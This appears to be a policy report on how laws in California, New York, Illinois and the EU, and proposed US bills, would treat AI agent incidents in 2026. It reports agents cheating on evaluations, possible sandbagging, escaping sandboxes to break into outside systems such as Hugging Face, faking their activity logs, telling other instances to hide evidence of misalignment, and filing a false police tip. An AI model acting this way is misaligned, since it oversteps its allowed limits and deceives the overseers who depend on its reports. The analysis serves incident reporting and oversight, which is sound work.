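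Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, makes a model look less capable than it is, so a developer might release it with too few safeguards. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR looked for sandbagging in GPT-5 and used an AI review of the model's reasoning to help conclude that it was unlikely. The review also detected many cases of cheating.

Cheating can make a test result almost useless. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded them. If METR counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, well outside the range its tasks can reliably measure. METR did not consider any of the three figures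 robust. It concluded, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art.

### How often models cheat, and what to report singly

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done so. Agents cheated in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks, according to the METR figures in Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. METR was not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

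Other testers report very different rates. AISI detected attempts to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs across five models, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Hamin and Edelman counted only successful cheating and found it in 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the method. On CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, rates ranged from 11% to 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

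Some of the newest models seem to cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8% on a benchmark by the security startup Gray Swan, although several other developers' models were still in double figures. Rates from different benchmarks are not comparable. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had a rate of 4.1% on Gray Swan's test and 11% on CheatBench.

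Models still take answers and fool graders inside sandboxes far too often for developers to report each case separately. At the lowest rate that AISI found, the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review would have produced about 11,000 reports. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended, "a common problem in training and evaluations". Periodic totals would be more useful to other developers, especially if they showed a jump after a change in training.

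Totals of reported cheating are better for following one company over time, using the same tests, than for ranking companies against each other. METR believes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, and a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more cheating than one that barely looks. Asking the models does not solve this, since AISI found that they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either.

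Some evaluation manipulation deserves its own report. If a model leaves its sandbox to take answers, the event is also a breach. A well-supported case of deliberate underperformance would matter to every developer, because it would cast doubt on tests they all rely on. Concealment may also deserve a report. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another instance of a model to hide evidence of misalignment.

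### The definitions applied to six cases

The table applies the federal definitions and assumes that routine cheating inside a sandbox is not "significant". The agencies leave that judgment to operators.

| Case | Type of event | Result | Deciding element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations' live systems from machines meant to be offline | Sandbox breach | Incident | The operator's intended boundary |
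| An agent completes a test on a machine wrongly connected to the internet and never uses the connection | Exposed vulnerability | Near miss | Foreseeable risk without an uninstructed action |
| An early Mythos model breaks out of its sandbox after Anthropic tells it to try | Instructed escape | Neither | The operator's instruction |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 submits a false tip to the Philadelphia police | Harmful action on a site it was allowed to visit | Incident, but arguable | An implicit limit, if the action was significant |
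| GPT-5.6 Sol extracts a hidden answer during METR's test | Evaluation manipulation | Neither | Not significant as a single event |
| A coding agent obeys the destructive instruction in the Amazon Q update | Prompt injection | Neither | An adversarial source's instruction |

The false tip is the hardest case to classify. The model had already gone beyond any sensible limit when it submitted the form, and the spam filter that caught the tip only reduced the harm. A developer might still call it a near miss because of the filter. Whether the action was significant depends on how the operator weighs the act, a false statement about a killing, against its small effect.

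An unused connection could count as one event or as one event per test run. A single wrongly connected machine might host thousands of runs, each carrying the same risk. One near-miss report about the connection would give other developers what they need, and reporting each run separately would add very little.

### Intent and effect

Some state laws make deception by the model part of the test for a reportable event. Arnold and Llerena think it is a mistake to require deception, because investigators often need detailed information to identify it, which reports are meant to supply. OpenAI's agents, for example, may have been deceiving their developer, or may simply have been using every available means to solve their tasks. Arnold and Llerena would let deception or loss of control trigger a report without requiring either. An event could also qualify because it was unexpected, indicated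 advanced capabilities in a dangerous field, or exposed a failure of safety or security.

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports them. METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an agent's motives, including whether it deceived people, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. An early explanation may also be wrong. Anthropic has withdrawn much of what it first said to explain the July incidents. AI tools can also mislead investigators. When METR used AI models to analyse the Hugging Face breach, the agents' reasoning often swayed the analysis, which METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called "very credulous" in The Indian Express.

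A definition based on observable effects avoids much of this delay, because investigators can often tell from logs which system an agent reached, what it copied and whose data it changed. But a definition based only on harm would exclude near misses, failed attempts at concealment and deliberate underperformance. A low score looks the same whether the model could not do the task or deliberately failed it, so investigators need some evidence of purpose, such as written reasoning in which the model plans to fail.

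The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require reporting when a model hides its capabilities or actions from monitoring, except during "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Deliberate underperformance is mainly a way of distorting tests, so the exemption could exclude most of the cases that matter.

Intent also affects the remedy. If a model misunderstood its limits, clearer instructions may be enough. If it understood them and carried on, the developer may need to change how it trains the model. METR rates incidents on two scales that help separate these cases. One measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and the other what it did to avoid detection.

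It is hard to establish what an agent knew, but lying to a user or erasing evidence often leaves a record. A reporting law could therefore cover such acts without requiring a finding about the model's intentions, and leave motive to a later investigation. The federal definition of a control incident already works roughly this way, because it depends on the operator's limits and on whether anyone instructed the action.

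### The objection about prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone gives an AI system instructions meant to override its own, sometimes by hiding them in a web page, email or document that the system will read. According to a Center for Internet Security report summarised by Help Net Security, language models are vulnerable to this because they do not separate instructions from other data.

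If an agent copies a retailer's customer records without being told to, the event is a control incident. Because of the federal exclusion of prompt injection, the copying does not count if the agent was following text that a criminal had planted on a web page. The retailer has lost the same records and needs the same warning in both cases. The Mitiga co-founder who criticised the guidance in TechRadar objects to the exclusion on these grounds.

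There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. The lawyers in National Law Review say the question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. Developers studying why agents exceed their instructions would learn less if the collected incidents also included outside attacks. The retailer's loss would also still be a cybersecurity incident, whoever had instructed the agent.

A developer may not know at first which kind of event it has, because finding planted text or ruling it out can take time. A company that would prefer not to report also has a reason to keep looking for an attacker. Some events will have two causes. If planted text tells an agent to fetch a file, and the agent breaks into another company's system to get it, the agent has arguably gone beyond both the attacker's instructions and the operator's. The agencies say only that injected actions are not the "primary cause"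 of a control incident, which doesn't settle how to classify such cases.

The line is even harder to draw because OpenAI's agents left notes for one another. An agent that broke a limit after reading another agent's note was, in a sense, following instructions. Treating the note as an adversarial source would exclude much of the group behaviour that made the Hugging Face breach so serious, even though the federal definition expressly covers "one or more" agents.

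Lawmakers could keep the exclusion in statistics on how agents behave but not apply it to warnings. A duty to notify affected parties could depend on what the agent reached, regardless of who instructed it.

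## Which breaches the law already requires developers to report

The federal definition of a control incident is not binding, and the laws that do bind AI developers use other terms. California, New York and Illinois require reports of "critical safety incidents", and the European Union requires reports of "serious incidents". Neither term covers sandbox breaches as such. In the three states, an agent can break into someone else's servers without its developer having to report it to the government.

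### The three state laws

Only California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was in force during the summer's breaches. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final text on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face announced its intrusion, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

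All three laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training that modifies the model counts towards the total. Because the test is computing power, a model can be covered before its release. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Every frontier developer must report, but the states can fine a developer for failing to report only if it is "large", meaning it has annual revenue above $500 million.

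Evaluators have no such duty. If a qualifying incident happened during an evaluator's test, the developer would have to report it, and might depend on the evaluator to learn of it.

The three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. The text of SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or the alteration or removal of those weights, resulting in death or bodily injury
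- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in circumstances that show a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

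Every category except deception requires actual harm. California's legislature narrowed some categories to events that result in harm through late amendments in September 2025, which also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. As a result, if a thief copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would owe no incident report under these laws unless somebody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena object that a law limited to mass damage or deaths gives governments little new information.

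### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

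When a reporting deadline starts running matters as much as how many hours it allows. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois also uses reasonable belief, so a developer in either state can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. California's law does not specify how certain a developer must be before it has "discovered" an incident.

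OpenAI's dates show how much difference this could make. It linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July. Counting from then, if the breach had been reportable under all three laws, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, before either deadline. But its staff had already discovered, after an alert on 5 July, that agents controlled its package software. Counting from that discovery, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen around 8 July, the day the agents got out again, and California's around 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

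Neither report would have gone to Hugging Face. The state laws don't require a developer to notify affected parties, except indirectly if the risk of death or injury brings in the police.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The final text of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Illinois has the same limits as New York. In each state, only the Attorney General can bring a case. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face one, so the embarrassment of a public lawsuit may deter developers more than the fine.

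Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. In California they use the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Hugging Face could have used this portal, but the law only requires Cal OES to review reports from developers. Reviewing reports from the public is optional.

Other developers receive none of these reports. State agencies can share them with other parts of government, but all three laws exempt the reports from public-records requests. Each state will publish an anonymised, combined summary every year or send one to its leaders. The first summaries are due from January 2027 in California, from January 2028 in New York and, under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, by January 2029 in Illinois. If few events qualify, the summaries will contain little.

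### Applying the deception category to the Hugging Face breach

Nobody has reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face breach, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the remaining category is deception. The law requires a breach to meet every element of that category. In July, shortly after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena concluded that this breach arguably met some of the elements but might not meet all of them.

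Arnold and Llerena thought it was arguable whether the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information, but in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

The evidence of deception has since become stronger. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, which goes beyond looking for the quickest solution.

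Under the law's wording, the deception must be a means of subverting the developer's controls or monitoring, so an agent that deceives its developer and separately escapes doesn't qualify. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a software flaw, and exploiting a flaw does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone. The faked logs fit the law better because they could interfere with monitoring, so a prosecutor might have a stronger case based on the logs than on the escape.

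The incident probably happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." The agents were taking a test based on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. The exception would more naturally fit the early Mythos test, in which Anthropic told the model to try to escape.

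The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question. Mission Local describes it more narrowly, as covering incidents outside an evaluation. The difference matters because most of the 2026 breaches happened during tests of some kind.

The hardest element to satisfy, according to Arnold and Llerena, is that the breach showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Autonomous hacking ability makes an agent's actions potentially more serious, but so do most improvements in AI. The breach caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the definition of catastrophic risk.

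One could reasonably argue that the breach was reportable. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. The legal test also turns on evidence of increased risk, so the limited damage doesn't settle the question. But anyone making this argument would still have to explain how a break-in to obtain test answers makes a disaster on the scale in the definition materially more likely. Competent lawyers could disagree, and a developer would have to decide within 15 days, or within 72 hours once the deadline changes in January.

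Several other 2026 cases fail the test more clearly. The law counts deception only if its target is the developer, but AISI's agents deceived the maintainers of a software project, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. The Claude models in Irregular's environments did not need to deceive Anthropic to get online, because the connection was already open.

### California's decision on the breach

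Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. An agency spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings about the faked logs, so his answer does not reflect the best public evidence of deception. He could still have reached the same conclusion because of the catastrophic-risk element.

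Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the hearing that no frontier company had reached SB 53's thresholds when the law passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. Reports are confidential, so compliance is hard for outsiders to check. A company that files nothing may have nothing to report, may have read the definition narrowly, or may be breaking the law.

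Other parts of SB 53 could still apply to the breach. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. A company might describe a sandbox breach in these summaries even if it did not qualify as an incident. Large developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can seek the same $1 million penalty if they do not. Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach. To seek a penalty, he would not necessarily have to prove that OpenAI missed a reporting deadline.

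Governor Gavin Newsom's office defended SB 53 to Mission Local as a law designed to change with evolving threats. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", so lawmakers would have to take that up separately. New York's office has more room to adapt because it has rulemaking authority and must include any recommended changes to the law in its annual report.

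California has taken other steps since the breaches. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans that revive parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed laws that create a framework for independent audits and a registry of auditors. As CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes them, these laws concern who checks AI systems and do not change which incidents a company must report.

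OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and an earlier bill that was vetoed. He believes the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

### The European Union's duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

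- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, and those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The deadline for an initial report runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

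| Type of harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the removal of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template for these incidents.

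The five-day category is the closest current AI law comes to a duty to report sandbox breaches, and it applies even if no one is hurt. Counting from 20 July, the deadline for the Hugging Face breach would have been 25 July. But the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that it need not report a cyberattack unless the attack also caused one of the harms listed in the Act. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

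The reporting duty may not cover unreleased models, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing of a model before it goes on the market. Most of the activity at Hugging Face came from an internal model, so a company in OpenAI's position could argue that the duty did not apply. That argument is weaker in this case because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, was also involved.

OpenAI notified the EU's authorities, according to GovAI, but the date is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the five-day deadline. As of 25 August, no European authority had publicly reported being notified of any of the summer's breaches, according to TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because a regulator can receive a report without announcing it.

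No public enforcement action appears to have followed. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, after the breach and OpenAI's announcement. The Commission can now fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which gives it far more leverage than the American states have. TNW reports that its enforcement unit has about 36 staff.

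Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with governments outside the EU if they have suitable confidentiality agreements. American regulators could learn of a breach that way, but nothing in this arrangement requires anyone to warn other AI companies.

### General laws on security and data breaches

CNA reported in September that the United States has no broad law requiring developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Some incidents may still fall under laws that apply to companies in general.

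Under rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A break-in that is disastrous for a small outside company may be too minor to matter to shareholders of Google or Meta. The rule also concerns threats to a company's own systems and information, so it fits the victim of an escaped agent better than the agent's developer. But OpenAI's agents compromised its own research infrastructure, and a listed company in that position would have to consider whether the damage was material. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing only in October, months after its July disclosures.

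All 50 US states require companies to notify people, and sometimes regulators, when certain kinds of personal information are exposed. Separate federal laws cover industries such as healthcare and finance. These duties usually begin with the organisation that holds the data, which can't warn its customers if it doesn't know that an AI agent has taken their information. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. In practice, notification under these laws may depend on the developer voluntarily telling the organisation about the breach.

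The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, will require operators in critical industries to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The duty begins only when a final CISA rule takes effect. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for that rule and moved its target to May 2026. CNA did not include the duty in its September account of the disclosure rules that could apply to AI incidents. Like the SEC's rule, CIRCIA mainly covers organisations whose own systems are affected. Under CIRCIA, the government could learn from a power company that an agent had entered its network without the laboratory testing the agent having to report it.

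The Federal Trade Commission can also take action against a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its AI. This discourages developers from making false statements about an incident, but it does not set a deadline for reporting one.

### Federal demands without a statute

The White House has asked for more than the law requires. Its September accord with the leading AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is one of the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Bills in Congress that would create a mandatory federal system have not become law.

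In October, after Anthropic disclosed the false homicide tip and the visa applications, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. The statement sounds stricter than any of the state laws because it has no injury threshold and no 72-hour allowance, but a developer that ignored it would not be breaking a reporting statute.

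At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put its vice chair, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process, according to Hoefer. The process is meant to let AI companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance the next day. That guidance includes channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies but concentrates on agents that exceed the limits their operators set. The task force is also interested in jailbreaks, where a person gets around a model's safeguards.

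The standards were still unfinished in mid-November, so developers had instructions to report immediately but no settled definition of what to report. A company could easily decide that an attack on another company's servers counted, but it would find it harder to decide whether an incomplete form on a public website did.

Federal standards, even voluntary ones, could become enforceable through state law. California and New York allow their agencies to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own incident-reporting rules if its requirements are at least substantially equivalent. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and would violate state law if it didn't. New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal system must also include independent audits.

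### How the duties compare

Binding duties on developers are even rarer elsewhere. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and that reporting duties mostly follow older rules for those who use or supply AI applications. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

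| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Do other developers learn anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Cal OES; a suitable authority for imminent danger | Not directly; anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same definition | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | Not directly; anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 |
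| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Same definition | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; a suitable authority for imminent danger | Not directly; anonymised yearly summary by January 2029 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine sharing |
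| SEC rule | Cybersecurity incident material to a public company's investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Public, through an SEC filing | Yes, but the filing may contain little technical detail |
| State data-breach laws | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies by state | Affected people and sometimes regulators | Only if the notice becomes public |
| CIRCIA, once its final rule takes effect | Substantial cyber incident at a covered operator | 72 hours | CISA | Possibly, through anonymised information from CISA |
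| Super Intelligence Force demand, with no statute behind it | Incidents involving a developer's models | "Immediately" | Federal officials; process unfinished in mid-November | No established route |

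## Choosing what a stronger duty would cover

Most of the 2026 breaches fell outside the American reporting laws because nobody was killed or injured. Lawmakers who want future breaches reported have to decide which events trigger a report, whether the duty covers models still in training or testing, and which organisations must report. By December 2026, politicians, officials and one AI company had made six prominent proposals, which differ on all three points.

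### The proposals and their status

Three bills are before the US House of Representatives, and none had become law by early December. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June, just over two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Its entry on the bill tracker LegiScan (2026) shows a referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Moran also co-sponsored Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require companies to be able to shut their models down. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the broader *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the same week of July. Both July bills were still waiting in mid-September, when the House was about to break until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

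Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). California's recommendations come from a report dated 16 November, which state agencies prepared with outside experts. They do not bind anyone until the legislature acts, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes. Legislators return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "full incident reporting", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Select Committee wants the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the technology-law society SCL.

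| Proposal | Trigger | Stage | Who reports | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Listed behaviours, capabilities and thefts of model weights; some near misses | Any, with an exception for some tests | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Leaves state reporting duties in place |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; concealment; interference with shutdown; loss of control | Excludes structured testing | Companies with large revenue from costly models | Leaves state reporting duties in place |
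| FRONTIER Act | Access to weights; loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception | Any | Frontier developers; licensed verifiers for imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides state reporting duties |
| Anthropic's draft | "Major safety incidents", in Baker Botts' description | Not public | Largest developers; registered evaluators for imminent risks | Overrides some state laws, including on incident reporting |
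| California's recommendations | A wider range of safety incidents | Oversight of training, development and deployment | Developers | Would become state law, which Congress could override |
| UK committee | Incidents and near misses | Development and deployment | Details depend on the bill | Not applicable |

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill has no near-miss category, and California could not add one of its own. In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. An earlier draft, published in June, included a three-year override of state laws on AI development, which had already brought Trahan significant pushback, as Mollenkamp reported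 for CQ Roll Call.

Moran's bill and the AI Kill Switch Act would affect state law mainly by exempting developers' submissions from public-records rules. A company could therefore have to report the same event separately to the federal government and to several states.

### Harm, listed events or near misses

A duty triggered by actual harm is simple to apply, but it would have covered almost no breaches in 2026. One of the triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act is unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. That is far below the state laws' threshold for a catastrophic risk, yet no publicly known breach appears to have reached it.

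A duty to report listed events even when they cause no harm would catch much more. The FRONTIER Act keeps the state laws' four categories but drops the injury requirement from two of them, unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the Act's four triggers therefore need no harm. The Hugging Face breach would probably count as a loss of control.

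The bill does not define "loss of control". In the Irregular cases, Anthropic could argue that it had lost control of the network connection, not of the model. A trigger based on a specific event, such as an agent reaching a system outside its operator's intended boundary, would be less open to dispute.

Judging by the public cases, such a trigger would bring roughly one or two reports a month across the industry. There are 17 cases: the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's GitHub post, Anthropic's four cases at Irregular, one case each at Google, Meta and AISI, the Australian websites, two US federal websites, Anthropic's four website cases, and the unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's wikis that the newsletter AI Central reported in *Profitable Panic*.

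That count is probably too low, because developers found many of these cases only after they went looking. OpenAI disclosed six more cases in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, though some may overlap with the 17. California's governor refers to "dozens" of recent escapes in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) but does not list them. A small office could handle even several dozen reports a year.

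A list of behaviours could produce far more reports than a list of outcomes. Moran's bill would require a developer to report any behaviour "expressing that the model is attempting to" deceive evaluators, circumvent safeguards or obtain unauthorised access, whether or not it was significant. Routine cheating on evaluations could qualify, and a single company would then have to file thousands of reports. But the bill also directs the Commerce Department to minimise ambiguity and undue burden, so the department's regulations might exclude minor cases.

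Moran's bill also covers capabilities. A developer would have to report any model that could materially accelerate attacks on important software, even if the model had never attacked anything. This would give the government early warning, but such a report is closer to a product assessment than an incident report, and several new models a year might require one.

Near misses are harder to count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines them as incidents that could have caused harm but did not. Paper Notes' summary of the paper gives an estimate of 300 near misses for every harmful event. If each of the 17 breaches counted as harmful, that ratio would imply about 5,000 near misses. The estimate appears alongside hospital data, so the true figure for AI could be very different.

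Reports of near misses can warn other developers, for instance about an open connection at a shared evaluator, before anyone is harmed. GovAI recommends that mandatory regimes include near misses and that independent investigators examine the serious ones.

Moran's bill is narrower, which would keep the number of reports down. A developer would have to report a near miss if the event was reasonably likely to happen, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was prevented only by circumstances unrelated to the developer's own safeguards. The bill gives a third party's conduct as an example. The software maintainer's refusal of an AISI agent's harmful code would fit that last condition, though the code might not have posed a serious enough risk. If the developer's own safeguard had blocked the code, the near-miss clause would not apply.

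That distinction makes sense for urgent reports, since safeguards are supposed to block attempts. But it leaves out evidence about which safeguards work and how often agents test them, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* lists evaluating safeguards as one use of incident data. Developers could supply that evidence in periodic totals, without reporting each blocked attempt separately.

| Trigger | 2026 cases it would catch | What it would miss | Rough number of reports |
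|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, injuries or very large losses | None publicly known | Every breach, and stolen weights that have hurt nobody | None |
| An agent acts on an outside system without permission | Hugging Face, Irregular, AISI, government websites | Unused connections and cheating inside a sandbox | About 17 known cases |
| Any attempt to deceive, evade or gain access | The same cases, plus routine cheating | Faults that no agent has acted on | Thousands from one company |
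| A serious near miss that only luck prevented | Possibly the refused code at AISI | Near misses that safeguards stopped | Probably few |
| Any near miss | Unused internet connections and failed attempts | Near misses that nobody notices | Unknown, perhaps thousands |

### Models in training, testing and internal use

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) called for a legal duty that would begin only after a model is deployed. The 2026 breaches make that limit hard to defend. If OpenAI's internal model had broken into Hugging Face without GPT-5.6 Sol, a duty limited to released models would not have covered the breach.

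Arnold and Llerena expect internal models to matter more over time. Developers will probably be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. If those models also speed up AI research, the gap between what companies and outsiders know could widen. GovAI recommends covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and the UK committee wants safeguards to apply throughout development.

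The FRONTIER Act would cover these stages. Its definition of an incident does not depend on deployment, and each report would have to state whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers would also have to send the government summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, much as California already requires.

By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act's exemption for red-teaming and structured testing applies to every kind of incident in the bill. House drafters finished the text on 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced its intrusion. In August, Lieu said the continuing hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass the bill this year, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). Nearly all of those hacks came out of tests, so the exemption could exclude them. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled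 environment, so Lieu could argue that this part of the exemption doesn't cover an agent that has escaped. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so that part could still apply.

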